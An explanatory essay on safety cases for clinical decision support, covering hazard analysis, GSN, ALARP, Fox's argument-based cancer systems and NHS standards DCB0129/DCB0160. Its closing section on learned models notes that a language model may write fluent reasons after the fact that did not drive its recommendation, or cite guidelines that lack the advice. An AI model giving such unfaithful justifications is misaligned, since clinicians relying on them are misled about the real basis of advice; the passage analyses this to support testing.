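# Safety cases for machine-learning decision support in clinical care

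## What a safety case is and why learned advice strains it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific advice, warnings or information for a decision the clinician makes. Older products follow rules that people wrote, such as a warning that two drugs on a prescription interact. Many newer ones use machine learning. Developers fit a model to past examples, and its behaviour results from that fitting. The latest products use large language models to answer clinical questions or draft notes. Because the clinician makes the decision, the software causes harm indirectly, through what someone does or fails to do after seeing its output.

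A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A dosing calculator may be safe on a ward where a pharmacist checks every order but unsafe in a clinic without a pharmacist, so a safety case for the ward does not cover the clinic. The operating context is the patients, users, data, workflow and purpose for which the developers claim safety.

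Britain's nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) reviewed six industries in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* and found that accidents had prompted much of the adoption. The Windscale reactor fire of 1957 led to a licensing scheme that required a safety case, and the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion of 1988 led to the same requirement offshore. Rail followed in 1994, with privatisation, and defence procurement in 1996. Regulators in these sectors came to set goals and leave operators to show how they meet them, which suits new technology but requires reviewers who can judge an argument. Sujan and colleagues found little published evidence that safety cases had improved safety in petrochemicals or rail. They also cite the official review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, which blamed a "tick-box" approach to safety cases.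 Health care adopted the method later. Habli, Sujan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* that the NHS clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 require a safety case for health IT. The first documented attempt to apply the method to clinical pathways ran from 2011 to 2016, according to THIS Institute's *What can safety cases offer for patient safety?*.

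### Claims and how to draw them

A claim is a statement in the safety case that needs support from further claims or from evidence such as test results, audits and expert reviews. Context defines a claim's meaning and scope. An assumption is a statement the author takes as true without supporting it.

Most of the safety cases in the following sections use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing these parts developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current definition is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal in GSN. A circle refers to an item of evidence, and a parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that leads from a claim to the claims beneath it. A rounded box holds context, and ovals marked A and J hold assumptions and justifications. Arrows with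 solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run from a claim to its context. The arrows may never form a loop, because a claim could then support itself. A hollow diamond under a box marks a line of argument that the author has left undeveloped.

An arrow in a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram means that the lower claims, if true, are supposed to be enough to establish the upper one. A hazard that nobody listed can therefore invalidate the step even when every stated claim is true. In the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's own teaching example, the strategy is "Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards", and the assumption attached to it is "All credible hazards have been identified". The reader must therefore accept without argument that the list is complete. The Working Group says that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true,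 but the drawing does help critics see which steps to challenge.

### Hazards and acceptable risk

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) defines a hazard as a source of potential harm. In clinical safety work, the term has a narrower meaning, a situation that could harm a patient if nobody controls it, such as an active amoxicillin order for a patient with a penicillin allergy. A cause is whatever brings the situation about, and a failure mode is a particular way the system, or a person using it, can go wrong and produce the hazard. Controls are measures that modify the risk, though IEC notes that they may not always have the intended effect. The level of risk combines severity (how bad the harm would be) with likelihood. Residual risk is what remains after the controls, and the team records all of this in a hazard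 log.

In Britain, residual risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test goes back to a 1949 court case over the death of a mine worker. An operator must adopt a further safety measure unless the burden in money, time or trouble is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If C is the burden and B the benefit, in the same units, the operator may decline the measure only if C > kB, where k is well above 1 but has no agreed value. In practice, as Sujan and colleagues describe, regulators divide risks into unacceptable, tolerable and negligible regions, and the ALARP test applies in the tolerable region. Critics object that the test accepts some preventable accidents, and they objected loudly when British Rail's cost-benefit analysis weighed against fitting automatic train protection across the network.

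### Finding the hazards

A team has to identify hazards before it can make a safety argument about them. UK government guidance for defence projects separates hazard identification, which lists the hazards, from hazard analysis, which describes each one and the sequence of events that could lead to an accident. Both continue throughout the project.

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, began in the chemical process industries. A team from several disciplines divides the design into parts and states the design intent of each part, meaning what it should take in, do and pass on. The team then applies a fixed set of guide words to each property of each part and asks what each word would mean there. The IEC's basic set is "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than", with "early", "late", "before" and "after" for timing and sequence. For a coolant pipe, "no"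 means that no coolant flows. The team records possible causes, consequences and controls for each combination that makes sense and leaves the rest blank.

This grid of guide words and properties makes a HAZOP systematic. For the search to be comprehensive, though, IEC requires the properties to cover every aspect of the design intent and the guide words to cover all possible deviations. The team also needs an accurate and complete description of the design before it starts.

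Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, adapted the method to software as SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). Analysts trace the data flowing between components and apply guide words for the ways a software service can fail: the output is missing (omission), arrives when none was required (commission), arrives early or late, or is incorrect. In clinical work, the same words apply to each step of a task, such as reading a result or issuing a warning.

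One of Pumfrey's trials shows that a completed hazard analysis can miss a hazard. A five-person team examined an avionics subsystem for which engineers had already completed a full hazard analysis using another technique. In two days the team covered only seven data flows, but among them it confirmed a suspected hazard that the earlier analysis had not described. The trial was tiny and some of the same people had worked on both analyses, so we cannot use it to estimate how often complete analyses miss something. The team also found that tightly defined guide words hindered its work, and Pumfrey concluded that guide words are mainly useful as "discussion starters". If that is right, the coverage of a hazard list depends heavily on what the people doing the analysis know about the system.

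### An illustration: the penicillin alert

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A hospital's prescribing system contains one rule. If the patient's record has a coded penicillin allergy, and the ordered drug is in a table of penicillin-containing products, a warning appears before the prescriber can sign. A short SHARD-style session might produce this list:

| Guide word | Failure mode | Possible cause | Control |
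|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | No warning for an allergic patient | Allergy appears only in free text, or a new product is missing from the table | Compulsory coded allergy field; monthly table update |
| Commission | Warning for a patient with no allergy | Somebody entered nausea as an allergy | Separate field for type of reaction |
| Late | Warning appears after signing | Slow connection to the record | No signing until the check finishes |
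| Incorrect | Warning concerns the wrong patient | Two records open at once | Patient's name in the warning |
| Human response | Prescriber dismisses a true warning or relies on a missing one | Too many false warnings; automation bias | Pharmacist review; training |

Automation bias, in the last row, is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. Clinicians can also treat the absence of a warning as advice. For example, a prescriber who expects the system to catch allergies may stop asking patients about them.

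Suppose that 200 orders a year would give a penicillin to a truly allergic patient, that the alert misses 2% of these, that prescribers heed every warning they get, and that pharmacists catch three of every four misses. Then one dangerous order a year gets through (200 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 1). This is the residual risk, and the hospital can ask what it would cost to lower it. The calculation assumes that pharmacists check orders independently of the alert. If they rely on the same alert, they catch none of its misses, and four dangerous orders a year get through.

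The top claim of the safety case is that the alert is acceptably safe for adult inpatients at this hospital, with electronic prescribing and pharmacist review in place. Six claims support it:

1. The team has identified every credible failure mode. (Evidence: the record of the SHARD session.)
2. The rule expresses what a competent prescriber would want. (An allergy specialist and a pharmacist review the rule and the product table.)
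3. The software follows the rule. (Code review and tests.)
4. The allergy records and the product table are accurate and current. (Audits.)
5. Prescribers see the warning in time, understand it, and still check for themselves. (A trial on the ward, then logs of dismissed warnings.)
6. The residual risk is as low as reasonably practicable. (The estimate above, with the cost of further controls.)

Claim 3 is about as strong as such claims get. The hospital's drug list has 2,000 products and the allergy entry is yes or no, so a script can test all 4,000 combinations. Claim 4 is probably the weakest, but its weakness is familiar and an audit can measure it.

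### The same alert with a learned model

Suppose the hospital replaces the rule with a model it has trained on past records. The model takes in the patient's whole record, including clinic letters, earlier prescriptions and laboratory results. It estimates the probability that this patient will react to this drug, and a warning appears when the probability passes a threshold. There are good reasons to want this, since the model might detect an allergy mentioned only in an old letter, or avoid a warning based on a childhood rash that was never an allergy.

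Claims 2 and 3 lose their support because the program contains no written rule for when to warn. The specialist therefore has no rule to review, and the programmer can compare the software only with the training data and the score that training optimised. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that better documentation would not fully solve this problem, because the intended function of such a system is so diverse, and developers and clinicians understand it so incompletely, that no concrete specification can capture all of it.

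The hospital can still test the model, but only on a sample of records, since nobody can run every possible one. If the model misses none of 300 allergic patients, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 3/300, or 1%, and that limit holds only for patients like those 300. Since 1% is half the miss rate of the invented rule, the learned alert may well be safer on average, but it is much harder to argue for.

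Claim 4 must now cover more, because correctness also depends on the training data. Bad records in the training set can spoil warnings for patients whose own records are perfect, whereas under the rule a bad record spoiled one warning. Clinicians mostly avoid giving penicillin to patients with an allergy label, so the data contain few outcomes for the patients who matter most, and no audit of accuracy will reveal this gap. A new template for clinic letters could also change the model's performance without any change to the software.

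The effect on claim 1 is less obvious. The guide words still work at the output, because the model's warnings, like the rule's, can be missing, needless, late or wrong. But the team can no longer complete the column of causes. For the rule, the team could trace a missing warning to an entry in the record, an entry in the table or a fault in a few lines of code. For the model, the cause may be a combination of features in the record that nobody thought to try, and the team has no description of internal parts, each with its own design intent, to work through. Controls that act on the output, such as pharmacist review, can still be used, but the team can identify far fewer causes to remove.

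That makes the safety case depend more on the people in claim 5. The old warning cited an allergy entry, which a prescriber could check in seconds, but a bare probability gives them little to check. Habli and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma, in which clinicians either take the time to form their own opinion, so the software adds little, or accept the advice blindly. Either way, they argue, nobody can assure the software in isolation, because the system now includes the clinician. This also weakens claim 6, because a 1% average miss rate may hide a much higher one among, say, patients whose history arrived from another hospital, and the pharmacists' rate of three in four may fall as they come to trust the alert.

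The difference between the rule and the learned model is one of degree, because the rule's list of hazards was never closed either. Its logic was closed, but new products, odd records and tired prescribers were always outside that logic, and the avionics trial shows that engineers can miss hazards in conventional software too. The difference is still large, because the learned model adds an open list of hazards inside the software to the one that already existed outside it.

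Habli and colleagues conclude that developers cannot fully settle safety at the design stage and should keep revising the safety case as evidence from use comes in. Before the system is used for any patient, someone must still decide that it is safe enough. AMLAS, a six-stage method from York for building the safety case of a learned component, gives that person better evidence about the data and the model. It remains unclear what could support or replace claim 1 when nobody can list in advance all the ways the system may fail.

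## Cancer decision support built on explicit arguments

From the 1980s, a group at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, led by John Fox, an experimental psychologist by training, built decision support that showed clinicians the reasons for its advice. *Recollections of John Fox* (Wyatt, 2022) reports that one of the group's early products, the Oxford System of Medicine, advised family doctors by applying a handful of general rules to many thousands of recorded facts. People wrote those facts and rules, so a specialist could read them, whereas the learned penicillin alert contained nothing comparable. The group's later cancer systems therefore show what a safety case can establish when people can inspect the software's reasoning.

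This work involves two kinds of argument. The software produces arguments about a patient, for example that she may have cancer because she is elderly and has recently lost weight. The safety case consists of the developers' arguments about the software, for example that it is safe to use in a breast clinic. Good arguments about patients are not enough to make a good argument about the software, because a program can give sound reasons in every case anyone has tried and still lack the one fact that matters for the next patient.

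Fox wanted visible reasons partly for safety. *Safe expert systems* (Fox, 1990) described growing concern about catastrophic errors in decision software, and about errors whose causes nobody could establish afterwards. Fox argued that a supervisor must be able to examine the options, data, assumptions and conclusions behind a decision, and to override it where practical. He thought classical decision theory, which picks the option with the highest expected value, did not meet this need. It gives little guidance on when a decision is needed, what the options are, or what to do when circumstances change.

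### The Logic of Argument

In ordinary logic, a correct argument from true premises proves its conclusion. Clinicians mostly work with weaker reasons, which support a diagnosis or a treatment without settling the matter. Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson (2013), in *Argumentation as a General Framework for Uncertain Reasoning*, a paper they first presented in 1993, defined a Logic of Argument (LA) for reasons of this kind. An argument in LA has three parts:

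(claim, grounds, qualifier)

The claim is a tentative conclusion about a patient, whereas in a safety case it is about the system. The grounds identify the facts and rules the software used to reach the claim. The qualifier expresses how much confidence the argument warrants. Fox uses these terms in *The CREDO stack*, a short later summary; the original paper uses "sentence" for the claim and "sign" for the qualifier.

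Qualifiers can be numbers. In one of the paper's examples, two independent symptoms support a diagnosis of cancer with arbitrarily chosen strengths of 0.7 and 0.5, which gives a combined support of 0.7 + 0.5 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.85. Medicine often lacks reliable numbers, so LA also allows signs as qualifiers. A plus means that the argument supports the claim, and a minus means that it opposes the claim. A double plus or double minus marks an argument as conclusive.

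The software then has to combine all the arguments about a claim into one overall level of confidence, a step Fox and colleagues call aggregation. They require that, in any acceptable method, adding a supporting argument never lowers confidence and adding an opposing one never raises it. Once a conclusive argument is present, ordinary arguments make no difference to the result. If a claim has conclusive arguments on both sides, LA treats this as a contradiction.

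The group's program for LA could only add up supporting arguments. The paper shows this with a small set of facts: cells normally have limits on their growth, tumour cells are cells, and tumour cells have no such limits. If a user asks whether a tumour cell's growth is limited, the program returns one supporting argument. It does not return the conclusive argument against unless the user asks the opposite question. To get a usable verdict, a designer must therefore collect the arguments on both sides and add a rule for weighing them.

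In a longer paper also titled *The CREDO stack*, Fox sets out the complete decision procedure in four steps. The software reasons from its beliefs about the patient to a goal, generates options that might achieve the goal, constructs arguments for and against each option, and combines the arguments to rank the options in order of preference.

### An illustration: choosing an antibiotic

The following example is an illustration with invented details. A doctor must choose an antibiotic for a chest infection. The patient's record shows that she once had anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, after taking penicillin. Amoxicillin is a penicillin and doxycycline is not. The software constructs these arguments:

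| Option | Argument | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin | It is the usual first choice for this infection | + |
| Amoxicillin | It works against the likely bacteria | + |
| Amoxicillin | It does not interact with her other medicines | + |
| Amoxicillin | She had anaphylaxis after penicillin | −− |
| Doxycycline | It works against the likely bacteria | + |
| Doxycycline | She needs to take it only once a day | + |
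| Doxycycline | It can irritate the gullet | − |

If every argument counts for one point, amoxicillin scores 3 − 1 = 2 and doxycycline scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the software recommends the drug that could kill her. Even if the allergy has a larger weight w, amoxicillin with k supporting arguments still wins whenever k − w is greater than 1, so enough minor advantages can outweigh the allergy at any fixed weight. The double minus avoids this by keeping the allergy out of the sum. It excludes amoxicillin whatever its score, which leaves doxycycline.

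Excluding amoxicillin now depends on someone having marked the allergy as conclusive, and on the record being right. Suppose an allergy specialist finds that the old reaction was only nausea. In LA, an argument can rebut another by opposing its claim, or discount it by undermining something it depends on. The specialist's finding discounts the argument from anaphylaxis, so the software can set that argument aside and return amoxicillin to the list. Safety engineers call both kinds of argument defeaters, a term for any reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step from the evidence to the claim.

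Suppose the allergy is real but appears only in a scanned letter, which the software cannot read. The software then constructs no argument against amoxicillin and recommends it for three correct reasons. A doctor who checks each reason will find nothing wrong. The penicillin alert also missed allergies recorded only in free text, but it just did not fire, whereas this system gives the doctor a persuasive case for the wrong drug.

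### From one decision to a course of care

Choosing a drug is a small part of treating cancer. The group's domino model places each decision in a cycle that links beliefs, goals, candidate solutions, commitments, plans and actions. *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making* (Fox, Cooper and Glasspool, 2013) introduces the model with the example of a patient who is rapidly losing weight for no obvious reason. The belief that the patient is losing weight leads to the goal of finding the cause. The candidates are the possible physical and psychological causes, and they determine what further information is worth collecting. Arguments for and against each candidate then lead to a commitment to a diagnosis. The diagnosis becomes a new belief, which leads to the goal of treating the disease. The clinician then commits to a treatment, which leads to a care plan and to actions such as clinical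 orders. The results of these actions change the beliefs again.

PROforma is the language in which the group wrote such processes down for a computer to run. Sutton and Fox (2003), in *The Syntax and Semantics of the PROforma Guideline Modeling Language*, published its definition. It has four types of task:

- An enquiry obtains data from a user or another system.
- A decision contains the options, templates for constructing arguments about them, and rules for recommending one or more of them.
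- An action sends something out, such as a message or an alert.
- A plan groups other tasks, which may include further plans, and can carry conditions for stopping early.

Every task also has a goal and conditions that should hold before and after it. One example is TADS, the breast clinic system that Patkar, Hurt and colleagues (2006) tested in *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services*. Its enquiries collect the family history, examination findings and test results. Four decisions then cover the patient's genetic risk, which scans to order, which kind of biopsy to take, and whether to discharge her, follow her up or refer her. A plan sets the order of the enquiries and decisions. At each decision the clinician sees the options, the arguments for and against them, and links to the guideline and the published evidence.

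This structure also gives a safety analyst the separate parts to examine in a HAZOP. A team can take the biopsy decision, ask what happens if it is made too early or without the scan result, and trace the answer to a particular condition or argument.

### General safety rules for chemotherapy

Chemotherapy is a demanding test for decision-support software because it suppresses the bone marrow, which exposes patients to infection and bleeding, and the range between an effective dose and a life-threatening one is usually narrow. In the early 1990s a cancer clinic might run as many as 40 trial protocols, each 30 to 50 pages long. The group was building a system, OaSiS, to help clinicians apply them. The work was part of the RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions) project, whose partners included Lloyd's Register of Shipping and a firm of solicitors.

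Peter Hammond, Adrian Harris, Subrata Das and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed written protocols and consulted clinical and pharmacy staff before the group put OaSiS into use. Their main report, *Safety and decision support in oncology* (1994), argues for combining informal and formal analysis of safety. A short companion by Hammond, Harris and colleagues, *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support*, sets out four general rules:

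- Prevent a predictable harm. If a necessary treatment has a hazardous effect, and another action helps avoid that effect and fits the plan, perform it. Patients receive fluids before chemotherapy because vomiting would otherwise dehydrate them.
- Warn about dangerous mistakes. If doing a necessary step wrongly could cause harm, tell the clinician. The drug piroxantrone needs a slow infusion because of the risk of seizures.
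- Do not aggravate a harm. Avoid an action that makes a treatment's hazardous effect worse or more likely if there is an alternative. Clinicians should avoid antibiotics that damage the kidneys, such as gentamicin, during cisplatin treatment and just after it.
- Do not weaken the treatment. Avoid an unnecessary or replaceable action that makes a necessary one less effective. Aspirin reduces the effect of one form of interferon, but indomethacin does not.

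The last two rules mainly check the clinician. OaSiS proposed a treatment, the clinician could change it, and the software tested the change against the rules. Hammond and colleagues found that simple if-then rules could not express the order of events or ideas such as obligation and permission, so they were experimenting with a richer logic in which a designer can write that an action is safe, authorised or obligatory. They did not yet know how best to represent a forbidden argument. Certain protocols, for example, forbid clinicians to reduce a dose for a reason that would otherwise look sensible, such as a raised bilirubin level in a patient taking etoposide.

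The outline of a later European project in CORDIS, the EU's research database, presents this work as a technique for dealing with unforeseeable hazards. That description has some merit, because a general rule can cover hazards that nobody listed. Among 100 drugs there are 4,950 possible pairs (100 × 99 / 2), and no team would review them all one by one. If the team records which drugs harm the kidneys, the third rule can flag a dangerous pair that nobody considered.

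But the rule only combines facts that someone has already recorded. Hammond and colleagues mention that doctors always give taxol before cisplatin because the reverse order can cause a severe loss of white blood cells. The evidence for this came from a clinical trial, and OaSiS could not have derived a warning until someone entered the finding. The third rule also applies only when an alternative exists. If the hospital has no other suitable antibiotic, this rule by itself produces no objection to gentamicin, even though the danger to the kidneys is the same.

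Fox and Das combined the argument logic, the domino model and PROforma in *Safe and Sound* (2000), their book on artificial intelligence in hazardous settings. Their formal model includes constraints alongside beliefs, goals, arguments and commitments, so it can represent safety requirements together with the clinical reasoning. In the interview *John Fox on AI safety*, Fox told Muehlhauser that RED had aimed to produce software at least as competent as people doing comparable tasks, and so as trustworthy.

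### Fox and Thomson's safety proposal

*Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Fox and Thomson, 2003), presented in 2002, then addressed what developers owe to everyone affected by their software, starting with legal liability. Fox and Thomson knew of no court decision on bad advice from decision support. After taking legal opinion, they concluded that courts would almost certainly find that suppliers owe a duty of care to patients and clinicians, and that disclaimers would give little protection. Since absolute safety is unattainable, they proposed that developers reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable and match their effort to the possible harm.

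Developers would start with a limited HAZOP and assign the system to one of four levels, which Fox and Thomson offered as tentative:

| Level | What could go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The advice itself could cause significant, avoidable harm | The system recommends a drug this patient must not have |
| 2 | The advice is harmless, but the system may overlook something that needs treatment | It ignores a separate condition the patient already had |
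| 3 | The system neither creates nor misses a hazard, but may fail to anticipate a problem | It does not tell other staff what someone has done |
| 4 | Nobody can identify any effect on death or illness | None given |

For levels 1 to 3, the team then carries out a comprehensive HAZOP. Each hazard it finds becomes an obligation that the developers must meet through the design and then test. In the antibiotic example, the hazard is that the system recommends a penicillin to an allergic patient. The developers could make a recorded anaphylaxis a conclusive argument against penicillins, then test the system on cases of allergic patients with many reasons in favour of amoxicillin.

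The safety case describes how the team carried out the HAZOP and how far the analysis went, lists the obligations, and gives the arguments that the design changes were necessary or sufficient. Fox and Thomson wanted users to be able to open a summary from within the application and get the full version on request. A doctor who reads that the developers never considered pregnancy knows to be careful with a pregnant patient, and may tell them about the gap.

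Fox and Thomson expected that even careful developers would miss something, because people misuse software and use it in unforeseen situations. They suggested restricting access to qualified users and recording data and decisions, like an aircraft's black box. They also proposed "guardian" functions to monitor use of the system, flag unusual or possibly harmful events, and intervene when a decision looks inappropriate or nobody has acted on a hazard. A guardian may catch a failure nobody listed by flagging unusual events, but it needs medical knowledge to judge whether a decision is inappropriate. If it draws on the same knowledge base as the advice, it will probably miss the same allergy that the advice missed. The pharmacists in the earlier illustration had the same problem when they relied on the alert they were supposed to back up.

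The initial classification can also go wrong. If the limited HAZOP misses the only serious hazard, the system is put in level 4 and does not get the fuller analysis that might have found it. Confusing the first three levels with one another matters less, since all three lead to a comprehensive HAZOP.

### What the trials measured

Fox wrote that every trial of a PROforma system up to that point had shown measurable benefits, and Wyatt counted 16 published studies that found clinical benefit. Fox was an author of all three evaluations described here, so none of them is independent.

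The first concerned LISA, a system for childhood leukaemia. After the initial treatment, children spend two to three years on maintenance chemotherapy, and doctors adjust the doses every week according to complicated rules about blood counts. The group wrote these rules in PROforma. In a trial published in 2005, 36 clinicians with varying experience each chose doses for eight simulated cases, four with LISA and four with paper records and guidance. They made errors in 54 of 144 prescriptions without LISA and in none of 144 with it.

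Zero errors in 144 prescriptions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%, by the same rough calculation used earlier for the 300 allergic patients. The real limit is higher because the prescriptions came from only 36 people and eight cases. Clinicians deliberately departed from the protocol seven times with LISA and six times without it. This is mildly reassuring about automation bias, though it doesn't show whether those departures were wise. LISA sped up novices but slowed down experts.

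Patkar and colleagues tested TADS with 24 breast clinicians, who each took five simulated patients through the four decisions with advice and five without. That gave 120 patient journeys in each condition. Clinicians departed from the guidelines at least once in 60 journeys without advice and in 16 with it. An expert panel judged that 16 of the departures without advice could have harmed a patient, compared with one with advice. Failing to biopsy a lump when the scans looked normal was one such departure without advice. In ten journeys without advice and one with it, a potentially harmful mistake ended in the patient's discharge, so colleagues would probably not have caught it.

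These are large differences, and some of the avoided mistakes were dangerous. But the panel that set the standard had also reviewed the system's knowledge base and the test cases. The system used 125 arguments and facts, and its recommendations matched the panel's exactly on all 15 cases, so its advice was always right by the trial's standard. The trial measured how often clinicians reached the panel's answer when the software displayed it. It could not test for automation bias, because that would require seeing how clinicians respond when the system is wrong.

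Patkar and colleagues also acknowledge that simulated patients, an unusually varied set of cases and volunteer clinicians limit what the results can establish. They call the findings indicative, pending a full randomised trial. The measured benefit was probably smaller than it would be in practice, because the software made clinicians in the comparison condition consider all the relevant data too.

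The third system, MATE, supports the meetings at which surgeons, oncologists and other specialists agree on a patient's breast cancer treatment. *Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings* describes how such a system can check all the available data during the meeting, including the patient's other illnesses, and link its suggestions to the evidence. *Using computerised decision support to improve compliance of cancer multidisciplinary meetings* (Patkar, Acosta and colleagues, 2012) covers a trial of the approach in real meetings at the Royal Free Hospital in London. Fox reports that the system's recommendations followed best practice significantly more often than the team did by itself.

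All three evaluations measured agreement with a protocol, a guideline or a panel. Agreement is relevant to safety because following a good chemotherapy protocol prevents overdoses, but it is a poor guide to what happens when the guideline is wrong or does not fit the patient. To find that out, hospitals would need to record harm to real patients, including harm from following the software. The published figures from the two simulated trials include no such data.

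### Readable but incomplete

The approach's greatest strength is that other people can find its mistakes. A pharmacist can read an argument and see that its evidence is out of date. Fox and Thomson also list automatic checks for contradictions and gaps in a knowledge base, peer review, and tests on standard cases. If a patient is harmed, investigators can trace which facts and rules produced the advice. They can then correct the faulty one and identify which other recommendations depend on it, a repair that has no equivalent for developers of a learned model.

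Readable rules are much less help in finding what is missing. Fox and Thomson concede that nobody can prove a medical knowledge base clinically complete or objectively correct, because it can only capture current professional and scientific opinion. Automatic checks can show that every option has arguments for and against it, but not that no relevant medical argument is missing. Fox and Thomson add that a system working as its designers intended can still give bad advice for a patient with an unusual combination of conditions, or in a hospital without the usual resources. The claim that the team has identified every credible failure mode therefore remains unproven, even when every rule can be read. Such software does provide a much better record of what its developers considered.

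The proposal also struggled outside the laboratory, although PROforma itself did well. Fox lists a national programme for family doctors in New Zealand and a symptom checker run by the NHS among its uses, and Wyatt notes that the publisher Elsevier bought one of Fox's companies, InferMed, in 2015. But Fox told Muehlhauser that attempts to make commercial products manage safety actively had made too little progress, and that with suppliers "safety always takes a back seat". He thought he had been naïve to assume that AI researchers would recognise a duty of care like that of drug companies, and concluded that the AI business would probably need regulation.

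Fox blamed commercial priorities and overconfident developers. He also pointed out that proving a product safe is expensive and may reveal that it does not work very well. The lack of rules probably mattered as much. Fox and Thomson had found no generally accepted standard for decision support, so a supplier could save money by skipping the safety case without breaking any specific requirement.

### Arguments from learned models

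Wyatt observes that Fox's ideas diverged from the data-driven methods that came to dominate medical AI, but that they anticipated later worries about interpretability and safety. The two approaches are compatible in principle, because Fox treats numerical schemes, including Bayesian ones, as special forms of argumentation. A learned model's output could therefore serve as one argument among others. In the antibiotic example, a model that reads old letters might contribute an argument, with a strength of 0.8, that the patient probably has a penicillin allergy.

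When software derives an argument from written rules, the grounds identify the rules it used. For the learned model, the grounds are only that the model produced 0.8. A clinician can see how this number affects the choice of antibiotic but not why it is 0.8 rather than 0.2. The argument accurately represents what the surrounding system computes but does not explain the model's own computation.

A language model can also write the arguments itself, in fluent medical prose. How well these arguments explain the recommendation depends on whether they were used to produce it. If the model produces a recommendation first and then writes reasons for it, the reasons may have had no influence on the recommendation, and deleting one would not change it. If the model writes the arguments first and a fixed procedure such as LA's aggregation turns them into a recommendation, the displayed arguments determine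 the result. A doctor can then strike out an argument that rests on a wrong fact and see whether the advice changes.

Even with the second design, the arguments explain only the final step. The language model still determines which arguments to include and how strong to make them, and no inspectable rule governs this. It may be biased towards one drug from the start and produce arguments to match. A tester can look for this by changing one fact, such as the allergy, and checking whether the relevant argument appears or disappears, but the test works only for facts the tester thinks of changing. The model may also support an argument with a guideline that does not contain the advice. A missing contraindication is harder to find before it affects a patient than it was in the Logic of Argument, because a language model has no complete set of rules that someone can read.

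## The safety case required in the NHS, and what other regulators ask

Fox and Thomson found no accepted standard for decision support in 2002. In 2009 the NHS in England introduced two standards for health IT, which cover clinical decision support and require a safety case. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a system, and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital trust or a GP practice. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* gives the current versions as 4.2 and 3.2, which date from 2018.

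Official accounts of the standards' legal force differ. NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards* calls compliance mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. NHS England says, more precisely, that the Act required health and care bodies to "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Parliament has since strengthened the law. A duty to comply took effect in July 2025, and since February 2026 the law has allowed that duty to extend to IT suppliers. The 2018 versions of the standards still carry the weaker duty, but NHS England expects future revisions to use the new powers.

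### Two organisations, two safety cases

The work follows much the same order under both standards. The organisation writes a plan that states how much risk it will accept, and keeps a hazard log in which it rates each hazard before and after adding controls. A safety case report then presents the argument and evidence at that point in the system's life. Neither standard requires a GSN diagram of the argument, so a report can be little more than a hazard log with some prose around it.

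Each organisation also appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, who approves the report. The officer is normally an employee or contractor of that organisation.

The manufacturer and the hospital each write a safety case, because the manufacturer knows the software and the hospital knows its wards. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, says that the manufacturer's documents must be good enough for the hospital to make an informed risk assessment. It also says that the hazard log must be complete, although no reviewer can confirm that it is.

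The guidance to the standards offers a matrix for rating risk, which organisations may adapt:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The columns give the severity of the harm. The death of one patient is "major" and the deaths of several are "catastrophic". A score of 1 is acceptable, and a score of 2 is acceptable if further reduction would cost more than it is worth. An organisation may accept a 3 only when further reduction is impractical, and it may not accept a 4 or a 5. The likelihood categories are verbal descriptions without frequencies, so two careful people can place the same hazard in different rows.

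### One hazard in both logs

This example again uses the learned penicillin alert, with invented details. The hazard is that an allergic patient receives a penicillin because no warning appeared.

| Entry | Manufacturer's log (DCB0129) | Hospital's log (DCB0160) |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | An unusual combination of features in the record; an allergy that appears only in a scanned letter | The same, and letters from before 2019 are missing from the new record system |
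| Evidence | No misses among 300 allergic test patients | A month in which the model runs on the hospital's own records without showing warnings to anyone |
| Controls | A low warning threshold; an instruction that a pharmacist must check every order | Pharmacist checks on weekdays only; staff load the old letters |
| Rating after controls | Major, low: 3 | Major, low: 3 |

The manufacturer uses the upper limit of the miss rate from its test, which is 1%. At that rate, a hospital with 200 dangerous orders a year would have two misses a year. If pharmacists catch three of every four misses, one dangerous order gets through every two years (200 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.5 a year).

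The hospital's clinical safety officer sees in the manufacturer's report that the figure depends on a pharmacist checking every order, but this hospital has no pharmacists on the wards at weekends. If orders come evenly through the week, about 1.4 misses a year fall on weekdays, when pharmacists let a quarter through, and about 0.6 fall at weekends, when nobody catches them. Roughly 0.9 dangerous orders therefore get through each year, almost twice the manufacturer's estimate.

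The second safety case is meant to catch this kind of mismatch. The argument was sound for the hospital the manufacturer had assumed, but only somebody who knew the staff rota could see that the actual hospital was different. The officer can now ask for weekend cover, or require prescribers to confirm the allergy history themselves at weekends.

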